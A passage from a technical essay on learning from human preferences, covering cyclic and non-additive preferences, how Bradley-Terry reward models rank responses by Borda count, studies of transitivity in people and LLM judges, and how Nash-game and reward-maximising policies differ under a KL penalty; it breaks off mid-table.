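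If the fitted scores mispredict how often y beats y', their errors against other responses must cancel this one, because y's average win rate is still correct. If we then sample y' more often and everything else less often, the errors no longer cancel. The old scores now give y the wrong average win rate, so the new best fit must have different score gaps.

The effect is easy to calculate for the 2/3 cycle. Suppose B makes up a growing share of the sampled responses, while A and C split the rest equally. People's preferences don't change, so A still beats C a third of the time.

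| Share of B among sampled responses | Fitted P(A ≻ C) | True P(A ≻ C) |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 58% | 33% |
| 80% | 72% | 33% |
| Approaching 100% | 80% | 33% |

A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, so the more often B appears, the better A looks compared with C. If C were the most common response, B would rank highest, and if A were the most common, C would rank highest.

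Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent's Elo rating rises when the pool gains many copies of an agent it beats. Similarly, with language models, a reference policy that often gives near-duplicates of one answer will raise the scores of responses that beat that answer.

Leaving out a pair altogether also changes the scores, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a three-way cycle to show that the omitted pair can determine which response scores highest. Suppose nobody compares A with C in the 2/3 cycle. The fit sets r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C) each to log 2, so the gap between A and C is log 4, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 1/3. B scores highest if the omitted pair is A and B, and C scores highest if it is B and C.

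A researcher can't detect this error from the data. The scores reproduce both observed pairs exactly, so the training loss is as low as any model could achieve, and a held-out set with the same gap would give an equally good result. Many preference datasets have this kind of gap. When annotators see only two replies to each prompt, as in Anthropic's 2022 data collection, the dataset contains no triangles, and a researcher has to collect more comparisons before applying the test.

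Munos and colleagues argue that when training runs for several rounds, developers would need to retrain the reward model from scratch. The responses that annotators compare change with the policy, so a reward model from an earlier round no longer matches the one that new data would produce. With a preference model, they argue, developers could keep the model and add the new comparisons to its training data.

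A scalar proxy removes this problem from an experiment. If the proxy's labels follow σ(r − r'), the preferences are additive. A learner with enough data then recovers the same score gaps whichever responses the experimenter samples, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. A method that copes badly with a shifting distribution of responses may therefore look more robust with proxy labels than with human labels.

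### Consistent people can have cyclic average preferences

Cycles do not require anyone to be confused. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom ranks three responses consistently:

| Person | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Majority | | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

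A randomly chosen person prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and the same is true for B over C and for C over A, which gives the cycle from the earlier example. Political theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. It can occur even if the three rankings are not equally common. Pásztor and colleagues show that a population with these three rankings has cyclic majority preferences whenever each ranking belongs to less than half the people. How often such cycles appear in measured preferences is an empirical question.

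In the behavioural interpretation of Bradley-Terry, people share a scale and make errors of perception. The people in this example do neither, but their pooled labels look just as noisy. A third of the labels for each pair go against the majority, and without annotator identities a researcher cannot tell whether these reflect carelessness or a difference of opinion.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This can include the annotator's identity, or the instructions when a developer pools comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. Jiang and colleagues note that a single person who weighs several criteria can also produce a cycle. Collecting all the labels from one annotator would therefore not necessarily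 prevent cycles.

In this framework, a person in context z assigns response a the utility u(a, z) and picks the response with the higher utility. The probability that a beats b is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), counting ties as half. The reward model reduces this distribution of utilities to one number per response.

### The fitted scores rank responses by Borda count

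Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data on uniformly chosen pairs, the fitted scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Applied to responses, it ranks each one by its average win rate against all the others.

A response with a higher fitted score also has a higher true average win rate. The predicted average win rate of a response z, Σ_y π(y) σ(r(z) − r(y)), rises with r(z), and the fitting condition makes it equal to the true average win rate. This also holds when π is not uniform, with the average taken over π.

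In some cases, such as when one response beats every other unanimously, no finite scores minimise the loss, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores. Each response's true average win rate then equals the predicted one plus a small multiple of its score. The two win rates no longer match exactly, but both terms in the sum rise with the score, so ranking responses by score still gives the Borda order.

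Borda count can pass over a response that wins every head-to-head comparison. Suppose a population has these rankings:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50% | A, B, C |
| 10% | A, C, B |
| 40% | B, C, A |

A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, so A is the Condorcet winner, and 60% of people rank it first. B loses to A but beats C 90% of the time. B's average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for A and 25% for C, so a reward model gives B the highest score. The fitted scores predict that A beats B only 46% of the time.

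These preferences belong to the family that Bertrand and colleagues study, in which A beats both rivals with probability γ and B beats C with probability δ. Their paper shows that the score puts B above A when γ is close to 0.5 and δ is close to 1. By the Borda result, B scores higher than A exactly when δ is greater than 3γ − 1. The reversal therefore cannot happen in this family if A wins at least two thirds of its comparisons with each rival.

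In the example, the Borda choice, B, may be the better compromise, because 40% of people rank A last and only 10% rank B last. A voting theorist could defend either answer, but a developer who uses the Bradley-Terry loss gets the Borda answer, often without knowing that there is a choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every training objective in preference learning implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions.

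Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, suppose the 50% who rank the responses A, B, C claim to prefer C to B. B's win rate against C drops from 90% to 40%, and its average win rate drops from 65% to 40%. A's average stays at 60%, so A now scores highest, as these annotators wanted, even though they have not changed their answers when comparing A with B.

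The theorem describes an idealised fit, with a finite list of responses and a score that can take any value for each one. A neural network shares parameters across prompts and responses, so changing one score changes many others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that RLHF also differs from voting because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes as developers collect data. The Borda result is therefore best read as a tendency of the loss, and an actual reward model may depart from it.

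### A score gap mixes strength with agreement

If 80% of people prefer one response to another, the fitted scores of the two responses differ by log 4, or 1.39. The gap is the same whether those people care a lot or hardly at all, and it is also the same if everyone is slightly undecided and picks the first response 80% of the time. A large gap may therefore reflect a mild preference that many people share rather than a large difference in quality.

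Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The omission is a small convenience for them, but a low-income student may need the information to see how to afford college. If 80% of users are in the high-income group, the score fitted to users' comparisons is 1.39 higher for the answer without the grant, however much the omission harms the other 20%.

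Suppose that leaving out the grant raises each high-income user's utility by 1 unit and lowers each low-income user's by 10. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the answer that mentions the grant is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on people's utilities would recover these averages, even with hidden context. To use this result, a developer would need ratings that mean the same thing for everyone. Comparisons are appealing partly because they don't require this.

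Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects people's judgments. On data that mixed comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two objectives. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also sharply reduced how often the model gave the higher score to jailbroken answers, where a prompt had tricked the chatbot into complying with a harmful request.

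A pairwise preference model would not solve the Pell Grant problem. It would correctly show that 80% of people prefer the answer without the grant, but not how much the choice matters to each group. The comparisons don't record strength of preference, so no model of them can recover it.

Pairwise probabilities also hide some of the ways people disagree. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that different populations can produce identical pairwise preferences. For example, one population might split evenly between ranking responses A > B > C and C > B > A, and another between B > A > C and C > A > B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so a perfect preference model would give the same output for both, even though B is nobody's first choice in the first population and half the people's first choice in the second.

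### Preference models also depend on their data

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model avoids the dependence on sampling because its target for each pair is the share of people who prefer one response to the other. That share does not depend on how often the pair appears or on which other responses people see. They acknowledge that they assume unlimited data and a model that can represent the probabilities perfectly. With finite data, a preference model is more accurate where it has more comparisons, so its errors still depend on the distribution of responses.

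A preference model that wasn't trained on A against C has to generalize from similar pairs, and its prediction may well be wrong. Its architecture doesn't force it to predict 0.8, but nothing in the data leads it to predict 1/3.

The two models differ once annotators compare A with C. A flexible preference model can learn that A beats C a third of the time and still correctly predict 2/3 for the other two pairs. A reward model can't correct the score gap between A and C without changing at least one of the other two gaps. With equal numbers of each comparison, the scores converge and the reward model predicts 1/2 for every pair, which reduces its error on A against C but makes its two correct predictions wrong.

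## How far measured preferences depart from a single scale

How much a reward model loses in practice depends on how far real preferences are from being additive. Researchers have looked for cyclic preferences in people, LLM judges and datasets of model responses. The main difficulty is noise, because slightly inconsistent answers sometimes make preferences appear cyclic when they are not.

### Counting cyclic triples

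The usual method is to record a winner for each pair of responses and count the cyclic triples, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Longer cycles need no separate search, because *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair is tied, any set of responses with a cycle also contains a cyclic triple.

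Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a shortcut that Kendall and Smith devised for checking the reliability of human judges. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting these from the total leaves the cyclic ones:

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

For example, if five responses have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, eight of the ten triples have a clear winner and two are cyclic.

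If a judge flips a coin for every pair, a quarter of all triples will be cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles. With many responses, no judge can produce a much higher rate. If 5% of triples are cyclic, that is a fifth of the rate expected from guessing.

When only some pairs have labels, a researcher can estimate the rate from the triples whose three pairs are all labelled. This is unbiased if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the results, but it needs a lot of data. If each pair has a 10% chance of being labelled, only about one triple in a thousand has all three labels.

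A low cycle count does not prove that a single score fits a judge's preferences, because preferences without cycles can still fail to be additive. Pokharel and colleagues also point out that a judge who draws a new random ranking for every run would never produce a cycle within a run. When they tested LLMs on prioritising homeless households and emergency patients, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs.

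### Why noise looks like a cycle

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and each pair gets one label. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 6.4%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about 13% of such triples will have cyclic labels even though a single scale describes the underlying preferences. This figure approaches 25% as the scores get closer together.

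Under a Bradley-Terry reward model, the log-odds around a triangle of responses sum to zero, so noisy labels are equally likely to form a cycle in either direction. If the underlying preferences are cyclic, one direction is more likely. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each, collecting one label per pair reproduces that cycle 30% of the time and the reverse cycle 4% of the time.

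One remedy is to ask each question many times and compare majorities. The majorities satisfy what psychologists call weak stochastic transitivity if, whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. Repetition reduces noise but doesn't remove it. A response that wins 55% of the time in the long run will still lose more often than it wins in about a quarter of 20-answer samples.

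Another remedy is to simulate how many violations noise alone would produce. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) calculate each item's average win rate. They then fit a curve that predicts the result of a pair from the difference between the two items' averages, requiring only that a larger difference never lowers the predicted probability. They use this curve to generate 1,000 artificial datasets of the same size as the real one, and check whether the real data contain more violations than the artificial datasets.

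Their measure of violation is stricter than a cycle count. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two. Any single scale satisfies this if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the preferences break the condition without forming a cycle. Failing the test therefore rules out a single scale with that kind of noise, but not a consistent ranking.

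Researchers can also test the Bradley-Terry model by holding out every comparison of certain pairs, fitting scores to the rest, and predicting the held-out results. Holding out individual comparisons at random is a weaker test if other labels for the same pair stay in the training data. Researchers can also fit scores for the same responses twice, each time using comparisons against a different set of other responses. If the model holds, the gaps between the responses' scores should be the same in both fits, apart from sampling error.

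### People choosing between gambles

The best-known evidence of cyclic preferences in people comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Harvard undergraduates chose between pairs of gambles, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). Each step from a to e lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. The cards gave the prizes in figures but showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. Tversky expected some students to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart.

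The first student in the main experiment preferred a to b 75% of the time, b to c 85%, c to d 80% and d to e 85%. If these preferences were additive, the student would have chosen a over e 99.7% of the time, but actually did so 15% of the time.

Six of the eight students in the main experiment violated weak stochastic transitivity, and a statistical test rejected it at the 5% level for five of them. However, Tversky had picked these eight from 18 after a preliminary session designed to find people with the expected pattern. The results therefore show that some people have stable cycles under favourable conditions, but not how common such people or conditions are. Tversky made the same distinction, saying the aim was to find out whether reliable intransitivities could be produced.

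Others disputed even the narrower conclusion, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, recount. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and argued that transitive preferences plus noise could explain them. In 2010 and 2011, Regenwetter and colleagues argued that a person might switch between several rankings, each of them transitive. They proposed a test that any such mixture must pass:

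P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1

The cycle with probabilities of 2/3 passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Tversky's first student fails on gambles a, d and e, where the sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But each rate comes from only 20 answers, which gives the sum a standard error of about 0.16, so the excess over 1 could easily be due to chance.

Whether people have cyclic preferences or switch between transitive ones matters a great deal in psychology but less in reward modelling, because a person who switches between transitive rankings can still have choice probabilities that form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. A single scale would still be adequate only if the observed cycles came from sampling error or from noise around that scale.

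Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to separate preference from noise. People decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to reverse their choice. If cycles were mostly noise, most of them should include at least one slow choice. They reanalysed two existing datasets in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. In one, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in 21% of possible cycles on average, and in 54% of those violations every choice was fast. In the other, the figures were 15% and 90%. Using a formal version of the test that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, they also found that a substantial share of the violations reflected truly cyclic preferences.

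The most common pattern resembled Tversky's. People accepted a series of small reductions in the prize for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize, which returned them to their original gamble. Although these experiments don't test it, people might judge text similarly, for example by accepting several small additions to an answer but rejecting the long answer that results.

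How often preferences form cycles depends heavily on the choices offered. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a known paradox in which each lottery probably pays more than the next, and the last probably pays more than the first. On these lotteries, a cycle could be the most common pattern. By contrast, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites several studies in which human choices, including moral judgements, were transitive once the researchers appropriately modelled the randomness in them.

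### LLM judges

LLM judges are easier to test because a researcher can repeat the same comparison as often as needed, with the answers in either order. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. They used four sets of three chatbots, some far apart in quality and some close, and averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders.

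Their headline rates of non-transitivity are 4.0–8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They treat any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and they count it as a violation if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Additive preferences can easily produce that pattern. If A, B and C score 0.16, 0.08 and 0, A beats B 52% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, so both count as ties, but A beats C 54% of the time, which counts as a win. Without the tie band, the rates fall to 0.3–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.3–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

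GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic most often when it compared answers from the three chatbots closest in quality, with cycles on 23 of the 805 instructions. Of these apparent cycles, 22 were among the 588 instructions on which swapping the order of the answers changed at least one preference. The other was among the 217 instructions on which order never changed its preference.

The prompt also had a large effect, so a cycle rate applies to a judge and its prompt together. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before it chose made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of cyclic instructions from 23 to 47. A checklist of criteria made no difference by itself, but with both a checklist and reasoning, the number was 52.

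Two other studies report similar or higher rates. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral Small 3.1 on eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions.

| Study | Judge | Material | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, no tie band | GPT-4-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 0.3–2.9% |
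| Xu and colleagues, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 0.3–2.0% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Four judges | Summaries | 0.8–4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |

The studies differ in their prompts and in how close the responses were in quality, so the table is a poor guide to which judge is best. The averages also hide a lot of variation. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, the violations were concentrated in a few documents, and on most documents a ranking would lose very little information about the judge's preferences.

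Averaging over many instructions removes most cycles. Xu and colleagues found none when they compared 20 chatbots by their overall win rates. The win rates still did not fit one scale exactly. The ranking depended on which chatbot served as the common opponent, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in all 20 rankings, one for each opponent. Some of this movement probably comes from almost equally good chatbots swapping places by chance.

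Chawla and colleagues' noise-corrected test gives stronger evidence against a single scale. They asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Nearly every combination of model and task had more violations than noise could explain. This held when they analysed each prompt wording and presentation order separately. The average excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 on city sizes) to 9 points (OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas).

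They then held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and compared a single Bradley-Terry model with a mixture of up to five. The mixture predicted the held-out results at least as well as the single model in most cases. It helped most on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city sizes.

Cities and isotopes have a correct order, so violations there can only be errors. DeepSeek-R1 14B seems to switch between treating Denver as the third-largest American city and as the forty-first (it is nineteenth). An LLM judge can therefore have preferences that no score reproduces, even when it is judging a single number. An experimenter who uses such a judge to obtain non-transitive preferences may be getting the judge's mistakes rather than the disagreements found among people.

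Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the car dilemmas and found three patterns. In the largest, with 59% of the weight, people protected children and pregnant women. In the second, with 26%, they protected law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, a disagreement that averaging the two patterns hides.

### Cycles among responses to the same prompt

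The evidence closest to RLHF comes from Pásztor and colleagues, who used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They treated the five attributes as five annotators and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model for each. They defined the probability that one response beats another as the share of the five reward models that score the first higher. For each validation prompt, they compared 20 responses, five from each of four language models, and found at least one cycle on 57% of prompts.

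That figure counts a prompt if even one of the 1,140 triples formed by its twenty responses is cyclic, so it can't be compared directly with the much lower rates for LLM judges. A third of all prompts had between one and nine cycles, so fewer than 1% of the triples on each of those prompts were cyclic. Another 2.5% of prompts had at least a thousand cycles.

These cycles also come from a vote among reward models, not from people's direct comparisons. The researchers counted lower verbosity and complexity as better, so those two attributes tend to conflict with the others. The reward models were often inaccurate, with validation accuracies from 59% for coherence to 78% for verbosity. The 57% figure shows that several reasonable criteria can easily produce cycles when combined by vote, but it doesn't measure how often people's own comparisons of these responses would form a cycle.

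### Why more responses make a cycle almost certain

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses, n, grows. They assume that at least three labellers each have a strict ranking of all the responses, and that the majority decides each pair. In the simplest version, the labellers' rankings are independent and every ranking is equally likely. The probability of a cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂.

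A calculation for three labellers shows where the exponential comes from. Their rankings of any three responses produce a majority cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, whose results are independent, so the chance that none is cyclic is (17/18)^10, or 56%. With 300 responses and 100 triples, that chance falls to 0.3%. The expected share of cyclic triples stays at 1/18 however many responses there are.

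A more general version of the theorem allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, λ, and a labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses, with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences.

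However, under this model a random labeller ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores of log λ, so a reward model can fit the population's preferences perfectly. Under these assumptions, the cycles are sampling error. They appear in the majority votes of a small, fixed panel whose members happen to disagree in a cyclic way. With more labellers, the majority for any given pair settles on the response with the higher weight. The theorem is still a good reason to expect cycles in the votes of three or five annotators on a large set of responses.

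The preferences of real populations need not fit a single scale. People with opposed values can produce cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and collecting more samples does not remove them. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of a population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

### How much accuracy a pairwise model gains

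If preferences departed far from a single scale, a pairwise preference model should predict people's choices clearly better than a reward model trained on the same data. Munos and colleagues trained both on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. The preference model reached an accuracy of about 0.78 and the reward model about 0.76.

If every three responses formed a cycle, with each preferred to the next with probability 2/3, the best possible pairwise model would be right 67% of the time. A reward model has to rank the three responses, so it would favor the less preferred response in one of the three pairs and be right 56% of the time. That is a difference of 11 points, so if such cycles explained the whole two-point gap, they would account for about 18% of the comparisons. The true share could be much lower, because a model that reads both responses together can also notice differences that separate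 scores miss, such as a fact that only one summary gets right.

Accuracy also misses some failures of the Bradley-Terry model. Accuracy depends only on which response a model gives the higher probability of being preferred, so a reward model that predicts 90% where the true rate is 60% loses no accuracy. Comparing the reward model's predicted probabilities with the preference model's on held-out pairs would reveal such errors.

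### Whether the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that reward models don't need accurate probabilities. Developers use a reward model to find the better responses, and any scores that rank responses in the same order as their true rewards will identify the same ones. The paper calls this property order consistency and shows that training with the Bradley-Terry loss is a way to pursue it, as is training an ordinary binary classifier to serve as the reward model.

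The comparison of the two approaches used more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotation noise, three types of reward model, four amounts of data and five random seeds. The classifiers were an effective alternative, which supports the view that the exact formula linking scores to choices is not critical, at least when a true score exists.

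The argument assumes that each response has a fixed true utility and that annotators disagree because each adds a random bias to it. The experiments do not vary this assumption. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, scores that agree with every majority preference exist if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. If there is a cycle, there is no correct order to recover. Even when a consistent majority order exists, the Bradley-Terry loss can fail to recover it because its scores follow average win rates.

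Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of a reward model's scores, but the RLHF objective with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose the KL coefficient τ is 1 and the scores of three responses change from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 1 and 0. The order stays the same, but the optimal policy now multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first response over the second by 20 instead of 2.7.

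## How the substitution changes the policy that a method aims for

Each method for learning from preferences aims for the policy it would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Reward maximisation aims for the policy with the highest expected score, and the preference game aims for a policy that no other policy beats. These two policies can differ greatly when people supply the preferences. With a scalar proxy, they are the same unless there is a KL penalty, and the difference the penalty creates has little to do with what people prefer.

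### A single score always produces a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats or ties every other response head to head. Suppose a prompt has finitely many possible responses, and let y* be the one with the highest score. For any other response y, the difference r(y*) − r(y) is zero or positive, so

P(y* ≻ y) = σ(r(y*) − r(y)) ≥ 1/2

and y* is a Condorcet winner.

Against a policy π, a top-scoring response y* wins with probability Σ π(y) σ(r(y*) − r(y)), which is at least 1/2, so no policy beats "always answer y*" more than half the time. If π ever gives a lower-scoring response, the sum is strictly greater than 1/2, so y* beats π and π is not a Nash policy. The Nash policies are therefore exactly those that give only top-scoring responses, including any mixture of tied ones, and these are also the policies that maximise expected reward.

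The argument holds as long as the higher-scoring response wins more than half the time, so it also applies to hard labels. It applies to IPO too, because a response's average win rate against the reference policy rises with its score.

Game-based methods were designed for preferences with no Condorcet winner, where every response loses to some other response. Pásztor and colleagues describe optimality as ill-defined for such preferences, which a single scalar proxy can never produce.

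The targets can also differ when a Condorcet winner exists. In the earlier example, where A beat each rival 60% of the time but the fitted reward model ranked B first, the Nash policy always answers A and the reward-maximising policy always answers B. If an experimenter replaces the people with the fitted reward model, B becomes the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy also answers B.

### Two solutions with a KL penalty

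In practice, both kinds of method include a KL penalty. The closed-form solution of the RLHF objective takes only a few lines to derive. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π ‖ μ)

Write π_r(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = τ log(π_r(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms in μ cancel and leave

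τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the unique best policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, shows that the same argument works with any function of y in place of the reward.

This generality also gives the solution of the game. If the opponent's policy stays fixed at π', the first player's payoff is the average of P(y ≻ π') over its own responses, minus its own KL penalty, plus a constant. That is the objective above with a win rate instead of a reward, so the best reply is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, and it is the best reply to itself:

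| Target | Policy, before normalising |
|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) |
| Nash policy with a KL penalty | μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) |
| IPO | μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ) |

The Nash policy π appears on both sides of its own equation, so an algorithm has to search for it. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) write the equation in logits (log-probabilities up to a constant). The Nash policy's logits equal the reference policy's logits plus each response's win rate divided by the penalty coefficient. The paper describes this policy as the fixed point that every algorithm for Nash learning from human feedback seeks.

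The reward solution contains a score, which has no upper limit, while the other two contain a win rate between 0 and 1. Suppose A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, A scores 5 points more than B, and τ = 1. Reward maximisation multiplies the odds of A by e⁵, or about 148, which gives A a probability of 0.993.

For the Nash policy, let p be the probability of A. A beats B with probability σ(5) = 0.993, and each response ties with itself, so

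P(A ≻ π) − P(B ≻ π) = [0.5p + 0.993(1 − p)] − [0.007p + 0.5(1 − p)] = 0.493

The p cancels, so the Nash policy multiplies the odds of A by only e^0.493, or 1.64, and gives A a probability of 0.62. The whole difference between the methods comes from the bounded payoff, because both have the same reference policy, penalty coefficient and oracle, and the oracle has no cycles.

| Score gap (τ = 1) | P(A ≻ B) | Probability of A, reward maximisation | Probability of A, Nash policy |
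|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.622 |

With a gap of 5, reward maximisation moves the policy 22 times as far from the reference policy in KL divergence as the game does. An experimenter who ran both methods at τ = 1 might conclude that the Nash method is more cautious or worse at raising the score, but either result would come from the units in which each method measures success.

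### Why changing τ does not fully remove the difference

When score gaps are small, the Nash policy at a given τ resembles reward maximisation at 4τ, because σ(d) is approximately 1/2 + d/4 near zero and a difference in win rates is therefore about a quarter of the difference in scores. This approximation fails for large gaps. For a gap of 5, the Nash policy needs a τ of about 0.1, rather than 0.25, to match the probability of 0.993 that reward maximisation reaches at τ = 1.

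With more than two responses, there may be no single value of τ that makes the Nash policy match the reward-maximising one. For example, if three responses have scores of 10, 5 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference policy, reward maximisation at τ = 1 makes the first response 148 times as likely as the second, and the second 148 times as likely as the third. At τ = 0.1, the Nash policy makes the first 134 times as likely as the second, but the second only 1.14 times as likely as the third. This policy gives the first response nearly every time, and the other two almost always lose to it, so their win rates against the policy are almost the same.

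Two direct methods, IPO and DPO, differ in the same way. Calandriello and colleagues study online versions of both, in which the current policy generates both responses and the oracle labels them. They prove that the Nash policy is the solution of online IPO, whose average update equals that of a policy playing the penalised game against itself. If the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward-maximising policy is a stationary point of online DPO, meaning that the average update there is zero.

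They also prove that with two responses, the Nash policy is never a stationary point of online DPO unless people are evenly split. Let h be the log of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of A. Online DPO settles where σ(τh) equals P(A ≻ B), while the Nash policy is where τh equals P(A ≻ B) − 1/2. Both conditions hold only if P(A ≻ B) is 1/2. In the example with a gap of 5, online DPO aims for a probability of 0.993 and online IPO for 0.62, even if both receive Bradley-Terry labels from the same scalar proxy.

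A researcher could instead try to remove the penalty's influence on the game. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) object that a stronger penalty moves the equilibrium further from the original game's, so the equilibrium may no longer reflect people's preferences. Their method solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats the process. They prove that the sequence of solutions converges to a Nash policy of the game without a penalty.

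The iterations could lead to a policy that no reward model would produce if people were the oracle, but with a scalar proxy they lead to the top-scoring response. In the two-response example, each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.64, so ten rounds bring its probability to 0.993, about the same as one round of reward maximisation. The iterations work exactly as expected in theory, but with this oracle they lead to the same policy as ordinary reward maximisation when τ approaches zero.

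### A reward-optimal policy that loses

Without a penalty, the two targets coincide because a policy is free to put all its probability on the best response. Munos and colleagues show that they can separate when a policy lacks that freedom, even if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their example has three responses:

| Response | Score | Beats y₁ | Beats y₂ | Beats y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
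| y₁ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/3 |
| y₂ | log 9 = 2.20 | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/11 |
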